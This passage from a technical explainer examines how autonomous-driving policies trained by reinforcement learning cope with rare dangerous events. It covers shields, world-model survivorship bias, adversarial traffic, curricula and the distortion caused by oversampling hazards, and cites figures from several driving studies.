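The methods also differ in when they protect people. A policy may still behave safely after training, but relying on that gives weaker protection than keeping a mechanism that can stop a dangerous action.

| Method | While the agent is training | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | Reduces harm on average but blocks no single action | Only through learned habits |
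| Shield | Blocks actions that break its rule | Blocks them too, if it stays switched on |
| Expert takeover in SAGE-RL | Hands over when predicted danger is high | Only while an expert remains available |
| Regulated expert advice | Offers help within a budget | Only through learned habits, unless developers add a stop rule |
| Recoverability policy editing | None, because the correction learns by trial and error | Corrects the policy in states judged recoverable |
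| *AutoAgent0* and Waymo's validation layer | None for the policy's own training, as described | Check each plan before the car follows it |

The stop rule in the fourth row comes from Abouelazm and colleagues, who made the car stop whenever the outcomes of its chosen action looked unusually uncertain. Success rose from 0.74 to 0.76, too small a change to mean much given the variation between runs.

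Protection during training matters most when a car is learning on a real road. In simulation, preventing every crash deprives the agent of experience it needs. A shield or an expert can still make simulated training more efficient, as the Ford study found. But developers have to test the resulting policy without that help to see what it has learned, and with it to see how the complete car will behave.

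## Why rare events are hard to learn from

Shields, experts and wider exploration all work on what the car does. At the hidden crossing, the danger also depends on whether someone steps out from behind the van, and the car can't make that happen more often by steering or braking differently. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, expressed this by splitting the behaviour of the agent's surroundings into two parts:

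$$p(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\varepsilon(s))\,f(s'\mid s,a)+\varepsilon(s)\,g(s'\mid s)$$

Usually the next state $s'$ follows $f$, which depends on the current state and the action. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, a rare event occurs and the next state follows $g$, which doesn't depend on the action. The car's speed is part of the state, so its earlier choices still determine whether it can stop in time. The car can therefore learn a good response to a pedestrian who has stepped out by exploring, but exploration doesn't change $\varepsilon$.

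### One event in a million rollouts

Suppose a dangerous event occurs once in a million rollouts. The probability that a training batch of 10,000 rollouts contains it is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 1\%$$

Estimating how often a rare event occurs takes far more rollouts than observing it once. If the event has probability $p$ per rollout, the standard error of the estimated frequency after $N$ rollouts is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$ times the true frequency. Reducing this error to 10 per cent of the true frequency requires about 100 occurrences, which takes about 100 million rollouts when $p = 10^{-6}$.

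The same scarcity distorts what the agent learns. Suppose that keeping speed at the hidden crossing now hits someone only once in a million passes. With the original penalty of 1,000 points, crashes would lower the average score by only a thousandth of a point per pass, and the reward would favour keeping speed. Raising the penalty to 10 million points brings the average score for keeping speed back to 10 − 10 = 0. But in about 99 of every 100 batches of 10,000 passes, nobody steps out and the average score for keeping speed is 10. In the remaining batch, one crash lowers the average to −990. The average crash penalty the agent observes is therefore zero in most batches and 1,000 points per pass in the batch with a crash, which is a hundred times the true average of 10.

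Common training methods further weaken the rare correction from a crash. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, so a single bad batch may not outweigh the 99 that rewarded speed. With GRPO, only one in 125,000 groups of eight plans contains a crash, and a larger penalty can't compensate for this rarity because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the other seven plans score the same, the crashing plan gets an advantage of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1,000 points or 10 million.

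A simulator can run 100 million 20-second rollouts, which amount to 63 years of driving, a tenth of what the Deep Sets policy accumulated in the Tartu experiment. But every update changes the policy, so old rollouts don't directly measure the current policy's crash rate. The simulator also has to produce the rare event.

### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) coined the term "curse of rarity" for the general problem that dangerous events are so improbable, and driving involves so many variables, that most driving data contain very little information about them. They consider the more common term "long tail" misleading because the shape of the probability distribution is not essential to the problem, which arises from the rarity of the events and the many ways weather, roads and human behaviour can combine.

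Their mathematical argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network's parameters. They divide the data into critical events $B$ and ordinary events, and assume that the ordinary events contribute nothing to the gradient on average. If $Y_i$ is the contribution of example $i$, there are two ways to estimate the gradient from $n$ examples:

$$\tilde\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i\qquad\qquad \hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i\,\mathbb{1}[i\in B]$$

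The first uses everything and the second ignores ordinary driving. Both are correct on average, but under a further assumption their variances differ greatly:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde\mu)\ \ge\ 10^{\,r}\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu),\qquad r=-\log_{10}P(B)$$

For a one-in-a-million event, $r$ is 6, so including the ordinary data makes the variance at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential, which is true in terms of $r$, though as a function of the probability the factor is $1/P(B)$.

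The further assumption is that the squared contributions are as large in ordinary driving as in critical events. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. The assumption fails at the hidden crossing, where the penalty of 10 million points makes crashes the main source of variance. Ignoring the safe passes there would remove little noise, and 99 batches in 100 would still contain no crashes. The learner needs more examples of crashes, for instance from a simulator that makes them more common, as Frank and colleagues proposed.

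The problem also gets worse as the policy improves. If better driving reduces crashes from one in 10,000 rollouts to one in a million, measuring the crash rate to within 10 per cent takes 100 million rollouts instead of 1 million.

#### What counts as a critical event

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of the article, write that the agent needs not only crashes but also near misses in which it avoided a crash. At the crossing, it must encounter pedestrians who step out in front of a slow car that stops in time, or it has nothing to compare the crash with. Liu and Feng would also leave out the uneventful part of a recording that ends in a crash.

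They left open how to identify the informative moments. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) tested several ways, one of which gives more weight to moments when the expert did something unusual, such as braking hard or swerving. This method finds dangers that the expert noticed and reacted to. It would probably miss the danger when an expert passed the van at full speed and nobody stepped out.

#### Ways around the arithmetic

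The figure of 100 million rollouts is for a program that learns only from complete occurrences of the event. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that a method can estimate rare events far more efficiently by updating each state's value from the next state's value, as a critic does.

Suppose a crash requires three steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100: a pedestrian steps out, the car detects them late, and the brakes can't stop it in time. If a simulator can start runs at each step, estimating the crash probability to within 10 per cent takes about 30,000 short trials per step, or 90,000 in total, instead of 100 million full rollouts. However, the proof only covers systems with a finite number of states, and the reduction in trials depends on having enough data from the intermediate states. A driving network that treats an empty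 pavement and an occupied one as the same state would combine the wrong probabilities.

Designers can also give the agent a signal before anything goes wrong. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) combines a large penalty for crashes with a reward at each step without a crash, and reports that the agent learned safe policies even when the crash penalty was zero. Like the bonus for driving more slowly near a hidden pavement, such a reward helps only with dangers the designers thought of.

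Liu and Feng also suggest relying less on examples and more on general reasoning, since people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours. But learner drivers already have years of experience of how people and objects move.

### Three kinds of rarity

Some situations are rare however the policy drives, such as a car going the wrong way on a motorway or a mattress falling off a lorry. Exploration can't produce them, because the policy's actions don't cause them. Developers have to add them to the simulator or wait for a recording. Even then, the agent can take many crashes to learn the right response. In Hu and colleagues' test with a pedestrian hidden by a truck, the agent had met nothing similar before, and undirected exploration often led to an immediate collision.

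Other dangers are rare combinations of common elements. An interviewee in Tech Brew (2026) compared them to Mad Libs, in which players fill the blanks in a story with unexpected words. Low sun, a wet road, a parked van and a running child are all familiar. If each appears in one scene in 100, independently of the others, all four appear together in one scene in 100 million. Exploration can produce a few such combinations. A car that arrives at a junction a little later might meet a bus and a cyclist together instead of separately, but it can't change the sun or the rain. A policy that has learned the elements separately may cope with the combination, unless they interact. In the example of the running child they do interact, because the sun makes the child harder to detect and the wet road lengthens the braking distance.

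A common situation can also have a rare outcome, as when a car hits someone while passing a van that thousands of other cars have passed safely. Exploration helps most when the outcome depends on the car's own actions. A policy that tries smaller gaps or higher speeds in simulation will soon produce crashes that almost never happen with careful driving.

Failures can lie very close to good driving. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched a library of 16,000 trajectories for ones that stayed, on average, between 30 centimetres and 1 metre from the expert's but still scored zero on NAVSIM v2. It found at least one for 86 per cent of its training samples, though a zero can mean leaving the road rather than a collision. Eight plans sampled from the paper's policy differed by only 2 centimetres on average, so the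 policy would rarely have found these failures by itself.

### World models that learned from safe endings

Developers can use a world model to generate dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. According to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), world models extend coverage of rare or dangerous scenarios. The carmaker Xiaomi already uses one for reinforcement learning. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a policy that proposes trajectories and a world model that returns the next states and rewards. But a world model also has to learn from recordings, which contain very few crashes.

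*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, November 2026) argues that the recordings are misleading as well as incomplete. The drivers who collect the data usually resolve a conflict before it becomes a crash, so even the dangerous moments in a log nearly always end safely. The study calls this *survivorship bias*, because the model learns what follows danger only from encounters that ended well. More recordings of the same kind would not correct the bias, because they would only give the model more evidence that dangerous situations end safely.

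The researchers tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings in which the filming car was in a crash. Each model received a single frame from about half a second before the collision and the path the car then took, and generated a 25-frame video of what would follow. The researchers also trained a "neutral world model" on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and footage from an accident data set called MM-AU. They gave extra weight to errors in the parts of the image containing other road users, since these areas are small but determine whether there is a crash.

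| Test | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash predicted half a second before a real one (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Crash predicted in harmless MM-AU clips (50 clips) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Crash predicted in routine driving from nuScenes (100 clips) | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| PDMS of the plans chosen in 200 NAVSIM scenes | 0.637 | not tested | 0.783 |
| Right choice before a pedestrian dummy crossed (30 frames) | 100% | not tested | 90% |
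| Right choice while the dummy was crossing (30 frames) | 30% | not tested | 100% |

The gap in the first row is too large to be due to chance. Even with 100 scenes, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 78 to 92 per cent for the neutral model and 7 to 20 per cent for GEM. Vista and GEM also predicted few crashes when the videos started one, one and a half or two seconds before impact.

The crashes disappeared most often because the filming car left the path the researchers had specified, for example by braking. In other videos, the scene froze, or the two vehicles moved at the same speed and the gap between them never closed. These failures made up nearly two thirds of all the scenes for both models. In one Vista video, a van vanished just before the impact. A policy that learned from videos in which its car braked by itself would receive credit for braking it had not chosen.

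It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the accident videos alone. Vista and GEM differ from the neutral model in other ways, and the study does not include a version of the neutral model trained without crashes. Vista and GEM had not trained on MM-AU, so its footage may have been less familiar to them. A single frame doesn't show how fast other road users are moving. People judged whether each video contained a crash, although they did not know which model had produced it.

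#### False collisions

The neutral model predicted a crash in 4 of the 50 harmless MM-AU clips (8 per cent), compared with 1 of 50 for each of the others. It predicted a crash in 86 per cent of real accidents, so it wasn't treating all dashcam footage as dangerous.

On the road, harmless scenes vastly outnumber crashes. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is about to end in a collision. A model that recognises 86 per cent of these scenes and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the rest would produce more than 100 false alarms for every crash it correctly predicted. A test with 100 clips of routine driving is too small to show whether the false-alarm rate is low enough.

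#### Choosing between two plans

The NAVSIM test used 200 scenes in which one of two driving policies, ExploreVLA or AutoVLA, succeeded and the other failed. The world model generated a video for each plan, and a program similar to PDMS scored the videos and chose the better plan. Always choosing correctly would have given a PDMS of 0.959, and choosing at random would have given about 0.48 to 0.58. By the same arithmetic, the program chose the successful plan in roughly four out of five scenes with the neutral model's videos and about three out of five with Vista's.

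The researchers then drove a van on a controlled route in Wisconsin and pulled a pedestrian dummy across its path in six trials, some with snow and some with the dummy emerging from behind a parked vehicle. A human drove throughout, at no more than about 4 m/s. Afterwards, the program used the world models to choose between continuing and braking in ten frames from each trial. With Vista, it chose to continue in 70 per cent of the frames in which the dummy was already crossing. With the neutral model, it always chose to brake in those frames. It made only three mistakes, each time choosing to brake just before the dummy began to cross.

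These results are encouraging, but the 60 frames come from only six low-speed trials, so they are not independent tests. The study also treats whatever the human driver did as correct, so it would count slowing before a hidden pedestrian appears as a mistake, even though that is the safer strategy at the hidden crossing. The model uses only a front camera and takes about 23 seconds to generate one video. Comparing two plans takes at least 46 seconds, so the model can't yet guide a moving car. Generating a training batch of 10,000 videos would occupy one graphics processor for about 64 hours.

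#### Evidence from other models

Other researchers had described the same bias earlier. *ReSim* (2025) reported that world models trained only on expert driving predicted futures that were consistently safe but inaccurate. In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that when a world model was given a path toward a pedestrian, the pedestrian could vanish from its prediction, and when the path led onto a lawn, the grass could turn into asphalt.

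World models that learn from a car's own mistakes can do much better. In *Jev with Foresight* (2026), a model that describes traffic in text learned from episodes in which an automated car drove among replayed human traffic. It detected 91 per cent of collisions, with false alarms for 10 per cent of safe actions. A baseline that assumed every vehicle would keep its speed detected about as many dangerous actions, but with false alarms for 17 per cent of safe actions. The test differs too much from the Wisconsin study for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that many collisions are not inherently hard to predict.

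A world model without survivorship bias can still leave out a rare event. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied the use of world models to predict what would have happened in a recorded drive if the vehicle had acted differently. In one recording, another car emerges from a side street. The model receives only the frames from before that car appeared, so it may generate a plausible future without it. If a car emerges at such a junction once in 100 approaches, even a perfectly calibrated model would leave it out 99 times in 100. Developers who want a driving system to practise a recorded near miss therefore also have to give the world model information about what happened next.

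### What optimism does to a policy

An optimistic world model can reverse the ranking of two strategies. In the original version of the hidden crossing, crashes cost an average of 10 points per pass at speed and 0.5 points when slowing. If the world model reproduces only a share $c$ of the crashes that would really happen, the agent learns these values instead:

$$V_{\text{speed}}=10-10c\qquad\qquad V_{\text{slow}}=8-0.5c$$

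Slowing has the higher value only if $c$ is above about 0.21. With Vista's 9 per cent, keeping speed appears to be worth 9.1 and slowing about 8.0, so the agent learns to keep its speed. With the neutral model's 86 per cent, the values are 1.4 and 7.6, and it learns to slow. The measured rates come from the last half second before a crash, so they are only a rough guide to this case. More rollouts would reduce the noise caused by rare events but would not correct the error caused by Vista's low rate.

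The same thing happens when a model only helps choose among finished plans. For one frame from the dummy trials, the scoring program gave continuing 0.75 and braking 0.59 with Vista's videos, and 0.06 and 0.98 with the neutral model's. The program rewards slowing if the world model predicts a conflict ahead, and forward progress if it doesn't. When the world model is optimistic, the program therefore both fails to penalise the collision and treats braking as lost progress.

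Wider exploration can make this worse. Suppose one proposed plan in 100 is fast but would cause a crash, the model fails to predict 90 per cent of these crashes, and a plan whose crash it misses always gets the best score. The car then picks a dangerous plan about 7 per cent of the time when choosing from eight plans, and about 60 per cent of the time when choosing from 100. *SAFER* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma. A planner that stays within the world model's coverage can hardly improve on the recorded driving, but one that goes beyond it relies on predictions that may be wrong. Extending the coverage would take experience of failures.

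Standard measures of video quality do not detect the bias. In the Wisconsin study, the neutral model's videos of routine driving were about as realistic as Vista's and GEM's, or more so, by three such measures. The researchers saw the difference in crash prediction only when they tested the models on scenes that had ended in real collisions.

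## Bringing rare events into training

A simulator can make a pedestrian step out from behind the van more often, which exploration cannot do. If someone steps out in one training pass in ten instead of one in a million, a batch of 10,000 passes contains about 1,000 such events instead of usually none. Developers then have to decide which dangerous scenes to add and how often the policy should practise them. The added scenes may be impossible to survive, and a policy that meets danger too often in training may brake for dangers that are rarely present.

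### Replaying and varying recorded incidents

One way to choose scenes is to find recordings in which the policy fails. The OpenDriveLab system described in *World Engine* (2026) runs the imitation-trained policy through recorded scenes with replayed traffic and flags every scene where the car collides or leaves the road. It flagged 5,340 of about 50,000 scenes from the nuPlan data set.

The program then rebuilds each flagged scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small coloured blobs that can be rendered from new camera positions. Road users are separate objects, so the program can move them. A learned traffic model generates their new movements, and developers can steer it towards a cut-in or a near-collision. One recorded scene can yield hundreds of variations. The policy is then trained in these scenes by reinforcement learning, with ordinary recordings mixed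 in and the usual penalty for straying far from the imitation-trained policy.

The researchers compared several kinds of further training by testing the resulting policies on 288 difficult scenes kept out of the training data. A policy succeeded if it went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Further training | Success in difficult scenes | Progress in difficult scenes | PDMS in ordinary scenes |
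|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 85.6 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 | 87.7 |
| Recordings of difficult scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 88.5 |
| Synthetic replays of difficult scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 82.6 |
| Interactive rollouts without the learned traffic model | 78.0% | 56.7 | 88.5 |
| Interactive rollouts with the learned traffic model | 88.9% | 47.7 | 89.0 |

Training on recordings of difficult scenes raised the policy's PDMS on such scenes from 47.1 to 59.2, but its success rate in closed-loop simulation didn't improve, perhaps because the policy can't learn the results of its own actions from a fixed recording. Synthetic replays did raise the success rate, but they cut progress by almost a third, which suggests that the policy avoided crashes partly by driving too cautiously. The full method had the highest success rate and kept progress near its original level, but adding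 the learned traffic model raised success by 11 points and lowered progress by 9, so some of the safety gain came from slower driving.

The researchers also applied the method to Huawei's production driving system, mixing one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones. In simulation, collisions fell by 45.5 per cent in rare cut-in scenarios and by 15.8 per cent in rare interactions with pedestrians and cyclists. In ordinary scenarios, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2 per cent. On the 200-kilometre road test, the original policy needed one safety intervention and the retrained policy needed none, a difference too small to support any conclusion.

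World Engine can only find types of failure that already occur in the recordings. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this by inserting new road users into reconstructed scenes. Developers could use this approach to add a pedestrian behind a van, but they would have to think of that danger first. World Engine's images also deteriorate when the car strays far from the recorded path, and repeated rounds of training tended to destabilise the small research model.

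### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In *adversarial training*, a second program controls a nearby vehicle and searches for movements that make the driving policy do badly. Testers use such traffic to find failures, but here the policy also learns from them. The two programs have opposite goals:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_\psi\ J(\pi_\theta,\psi)$$

The policy's parameters $\theta$ should maximise the expected return $J$, while the adversary's parameters $\psi$ should minimise it. Without further limits, the adversary could ram the car, so developers usually restrict it to movements that are plausible under a traffic model. A common method, Closed-loop Adversarial Training (CAT), takes several likely trajectories for another vehicle and favours those most likely to lead to a collision with the policy's car.

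*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a system called ADV-0, whose adversary tries to lower the policy's whole return. It can therefore also discover manoeuvres that make the car stall at a junction or leave its route. The adversary proposes several trajectories, and the program estimates the policy's return $\hat J$ against each by comparing it with paths the car has recently driven. It then chooses trajectory $Y$ with a probability proportional to

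$$e^{-\hat J(Y)/\tau}$$

If two trajectories differ by $\tau$ in estimated return, the more harmful one is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The program also adjusts the adversary by *preference learning*, in which it pairs trajectories and makes the more harmful one in each pair more likely in future. It repeats this as the policy improves, so the search for new weaknesses continues.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the adversary favors harmful trajectories, and an intermediate value worked best. When $\tau$ was close to zero, the program nearly always chose the most harmful trajectory and the policy learned less well, probably because the adversary was too difficult for it early in training. When $\tau$ was very high, the choice was almost random and seldom exposed a weakness.

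### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An adversary rewarded for collisions can produce unavoidable ones, such as when a car in the next lane swerves into the side of the car the policy is driving. If every available action ends in the same crash, the reward doesn't distinguish between them, so the policy can't learn which is better. Such scenes can also make the policy too cautious, because it learns that driving near other cars ends badly whatever it does.

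*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that adversarial training can do harm. In dangerous simulated traffic, a policy trained with CAT crashed in 57 per cent of runs, averaged over three maps, compared with 48 per cent for a baseline trained without an adversary. A policy trained with the researchers' own system, in which a vision-language model edits the path of a nearby vehicle, crashed in 34 per cent. The comparison is not entirely fair to CAT, because the researchers had adapted CAT from another simulator and used their own adversary to generate the dangerous test traffic.

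One reply to the objection is to remove the impossible scenes. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) had a rule-based expert drive through each scene their adversary generated. A scene counted as solvable if the expert avoided a collision and completed at least 85 per cent of the route. They then used preference learning to make the adversary generate solvable scenes more often. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, while the average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the remaining scenes were about as dangerous as before.

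But even before this change, 96 per cent of the scenes were solvable, so impossible crashes were a small part of the problem in this experiment. The test is also imperfect. The expert has access to every other vehicle's exact future path, so it can avoid crashes that a driver without this information could not. But it mostly reacts by braking, so it can fail in scenes where a driver could avoid a crash by swerving.

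A policy can still learn from a crash that no driver could avoid if the reward depends on the speed of impact. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h before a collision removes 64 per cent of the car's kinetic energy. Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on when the scene begins. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van five metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, the car can't stop in time, but it could have slowed before it reached the van. If developers start the scene when the pedestrian appears, they leave out the decision to slow down early, which the policy most needs to learn.

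### Restarting where the policy did badly

Most of a run that ends in danger is uneventful. If only the last two seconds of a 20-second run are dangerous, nine tenths of the training time goes to driving the policy already does well. A simulator can avoid this by saving the state just before the danger and starting new runs from there.

Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, developed a method called RARE that chooses these starting points automatically. During training, the program stores states that are unfamiliar or where the policy's value estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next. At regular intervals, it pauses learning and runs the policy many times from each stored state to measure how well it does. It then estimates the *regret*, which is the gap between the best possible performance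 and the current one:

$$\hat R(s)=E_{\text{best}}(s)-E_\pi(s)$$

Here $E_\pi(s)$ is the current policy's success rate from state $s$, and $E_{\text{best}}(s)$ is the best success rate the program has measured so far in similar states. The program starts more runs from states where the regret is high. It also keeps using the original starting points so that the policy doesn't get worse at handling them.

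Suppose the policy always hits a pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead, and no earlier version did better. The regret is zero, so the program doesn't select this state for practice. Now suppose the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. The policy stops in time in 40 per cent of runs, but an earlier version did so in 90 per cent, so the regret is 0.5. A program that chose the states with the most failures would select the five-metre case instead.

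However, the best result so far may be much worse than what is possible. If no version of the policy has ever slowed before the van, the program has no record of the better result. It sets $E_{\text{best}}$ to 1 for an entirely new state, but the estimated regret can fall to zero once it has measured the policy's poor performance there. RARE then moves practice elsewhere, even though a safer strategy exists.

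Gros and colleagues tested the method on two simple problems. In one, a car on a grid had to reach a finish line without hitting a wall. On one map, it succeeded with a probability of 0.74 after training with RARE, compared with 0.50 for a standard algorithm and 0.65 for Go-Explore, a method that restarts from rarely visited states. The second was a small grid world with moving obstacles. These results support choosing restart states by regret, but neither problem included traffic that reacts to the car.

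### Choosing what to practise next

A *curriculum* decides which scenarios the policy trains on and when. It can favour scenarios with mixed results. Curious-VLA's scene filter does this by scoring each scenario as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. This score is highest when the policy succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails.

Choosing scenarios adaptively can save a lot of computation. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) prioritised the scenarios that seemed most useful for improving the policy. Their policy reached a 99 per cent success rate a billion steps earlier than one trained on all scenarios equally often, and training took 77 per cent less time. This is strong evidence that the method speeds up training, but a policy with a 99 per cent success rate still fails in one of every 100 scenarios.

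Measuring $p$ for every scenario takes many simulations, and the result goes out of date as the policy changes. Mei and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict it. The network's inputs are the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, which they call its behavioural fingerprint, the actions the policy would take in the scenario, and estimates of those actions' value. The program then gives each scenario a weight of $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the predicted success rate, so a scenario with a predicted success rate of 10 per cent gets nine times the weight of one with 90 per cent. Unlike $p(1-p)$, this weight is highest where the policy is certain to fail, so the method depends on the adversary producing solvable scenes.

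Mei and colleagues trained on 382 scenes from Waymo recordings and tested on 98 others.

| Training scenes and how they were chosen | Crash rate in normal traffic | Crash rate in adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes, at random | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| CAT, at random | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| Solvable adversarial scenes, at random | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| Solvable adversarial scenes, by fixed difficulty | 14.70% | 35.50% |
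| Solvable adversarial scenes, by past results | 14.85% | 34.97% |
| Solvable adversarial scenes, by predicted success | 11.80% | 31.37% |

The full method had the lowest crash rate in both kinds of traffic and completed more of the route than any other method. Its gain over CAT in normal traffic is fairly convincing, though it amounts to about 12 crashes instead of 16 in 98 scenes. The prediction network's contribution is less certain, because it lowered the crash rate in adversarial traffic by 1.9 points compared with random choice, while the standard deviation between runs was 3.5 points. The full method needed 40.6 per cent fewer steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16 per cent, but this count excludes the simulations used to train the prediction network and test whether the scenes were solvable.

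These methods all assume in advance what makes a scenario worth practising, such as its difficulty or danger. *Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared ten mixtures of scenarios that differed in properties such as traffic density, speed and road layout. A copy of the policy trained on each mixture for 25,000 steps, and all the copies then took the same test. The next generation inherited the settings of the most successful mixtures, with some changes, along with the policies trained on them. The title refers to Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit abilities their parents acquired during life.

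Over 12 generations, the successful mixtures began with dense traffic, then shifted to smooth driving with large gaps, and then to fast, crowded traffic. Later they concentrated on difficult road layouts, and they ended with calm traffic and large safety margins. Neither difficulty nor danger increased steadily over the sequence. Ye and colleagues turned this pattern into a fixed six-stage schedule and used it to train five new policies.

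The schedule scored 82.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 80.1 for CAT, 79.8 for an easy-to-hard curriculum and 78.6 for recorded scenes. On the Waymo test scenes, its policies collided in 13.2 per cent of runs, compared with 16.2 per cent for CAT. On scenes from a second data set, nuScenes, they collided slightly more often than CAT's policies (21.9 compared with 20.0 per cent) but left the road half as often. Training with the schedule takes 300,000 steps, but discovering it took 3 million. Ye and colleagues did not test the six stages in a different order, so it is unclear whether the order matters or only the variety.

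### Generated camera and lidar data

The adversaries in these studies change how vehicles move, but they can't produce images of an animal or a flood that the car's cameras have never recorded. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates matching camera images and lidar data (laser measurements of distance). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. This lets Waymo generate scenes its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or a flooded street.

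Engineers can control a scene by changing what the tested car does, rearranging the road and its users, or describing the weather, time of day or whole scene in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the data that Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo reports that the simulation stays realistic when the car takes a very different route from the recorded one, whereas reconstructions made with Gaussian splatting break down.

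For the model to teach good driving, its elephant has to look convincing and move as a real one would when a car approaches. The model could also make dangerous scenes end too safely, as *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* found with two other models. Waymo's announcement includes many examples but no measurements of how accurately the model predicts crashes or how much training with it improves the Driver.

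*M4World* (2026) tests generated data more directly, though on a small scale. It used a few clips to adapt a world model to generate scenes with a truck carrying trees. Training on these scenes made a detection system substantially better at recognising such trucks and changed its detection of ordinary objects little. This shows that generated images can help with a specific rare object, though recognising the truck is only the first step towards driving safely around it.

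### When practice makes danger seem common

Adding rare events also changes how likely they appear to be. Suppose braking costs 2 points, a crash costs 1,000, and braking always prevents the crash. Braking is worthwhile if

$$P(\text{crash without braking})\times1000>2$$

which means that the risk must be above 0.2 per cent. Now suppose the real risk is 0.001 per cent, but developers include the hazard in 10 per cent of training runs so that the policy encounters it often enough to learn. In training, keeping speed costs 100 points per run on average, so the policy learns to brake. On the road, keeping speed would cost only 0.01 points, and the policy pays 2 points to avoid it every time.

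This harm arises only where the policy cannot distinguish the dangerous case from the ordinary one in advance. If a ball rolls into the road every time a child is about to follow, and at no other time, the policy can learn to brake for the ball and keep its speed otherwise. Training on more of these cases speeds up learning without changing the right decision. At the hidden crossing, however, the policy has to make one decision for both cases, and that decision depends on how often a pedestrian appears behind the van in training.

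An unreliable clue only partly solves the problem. Suppose a shadow is visible in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In training, 91 per cent of the cases with a shadow are dangerous. On the road, where the hazard is much rarer, only 0.09 per cent are, which is still below the threshold for braking.

One solution is to weight the runs by how common they really are when calculating the policy's average return. In this example, each dangerous run would get a weight of 0.0001 and each ordinary run a weight of about 1.11. The policy still trains on many examples of the hazard, but the average reflects the hazard's real frequency. This works only if developers know that frequency. If the real risk were 0.3 per cent, braking would become the right choice.

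Developers can also simply include fewer dangerous scenes. In the VILTA experiments, Chen and colleagues varied the number of ordinary scenarios for each dangerous one:

| Ordinary scenarios per dangerous one | Crash rate in dangerous traffic | Crash rate in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 27% | 20% |
| 8 | 30% | 23% |
| 16 | 30% | 17% |

The policy trained with the highest share of dangerous scenarios did worst in both ordinary and dangerous traffic. The differences among the other three policies are too small to identify the best from only three training runs per setting, although Chen and colleagues favour the setting of eight because it gave the fewest collisions per kilometre in dangerous traffic. A more moderate mixture reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because even one dangerous scenario in 17 is far more than a car meets on the road. So developers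 also need to measure how often the trained policy brakes without cause in ordinary traffic.

### Dangers left out of training

Developers can't include every possible danger in training, so it matters whether training on some dangers helps with others. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* offers some of the best evidence because it tested each policy against several adversaries. The crash rates below are averages over six reinforcement learning algorithms, each trained five times.

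| Traffic in the test | Trained on recorded scenes | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| ADV-0's adversary | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| CAT's adversary | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| SAGE, another adversary | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| A rule-based adversary | 31.0% | 26.1% | 21.7% |

Compared with training on recorded scenes, training with ADV-0 reduced crashes by 23 per cent against its own adversary and by 22 to 30 per cent against the three adversaries not used in its training. Policies trained with ADV-0 also did better against CAT's adversary than policies trained with CAT. The ADV-0 policies had therefore learned more than how to beat one opponent. But crashes also fell by 24 per cent in recorded traffic, so much of the improvement may come from better driving in general rather than a special ability to handle emergencies.

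The researchers also tested the policies on recordings of real dangerous or unusual situations that they had kept out of training. When the surrounding traffic reacted to the car, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63 per cent of these scenes, compared with 83 per cent for those trained with CAT and 90 per cent for those trained on recorded scenes. This is encouraging, but the test scenes came from the same Waymo data set as the training scenes and may have contained similar kinds of danger.

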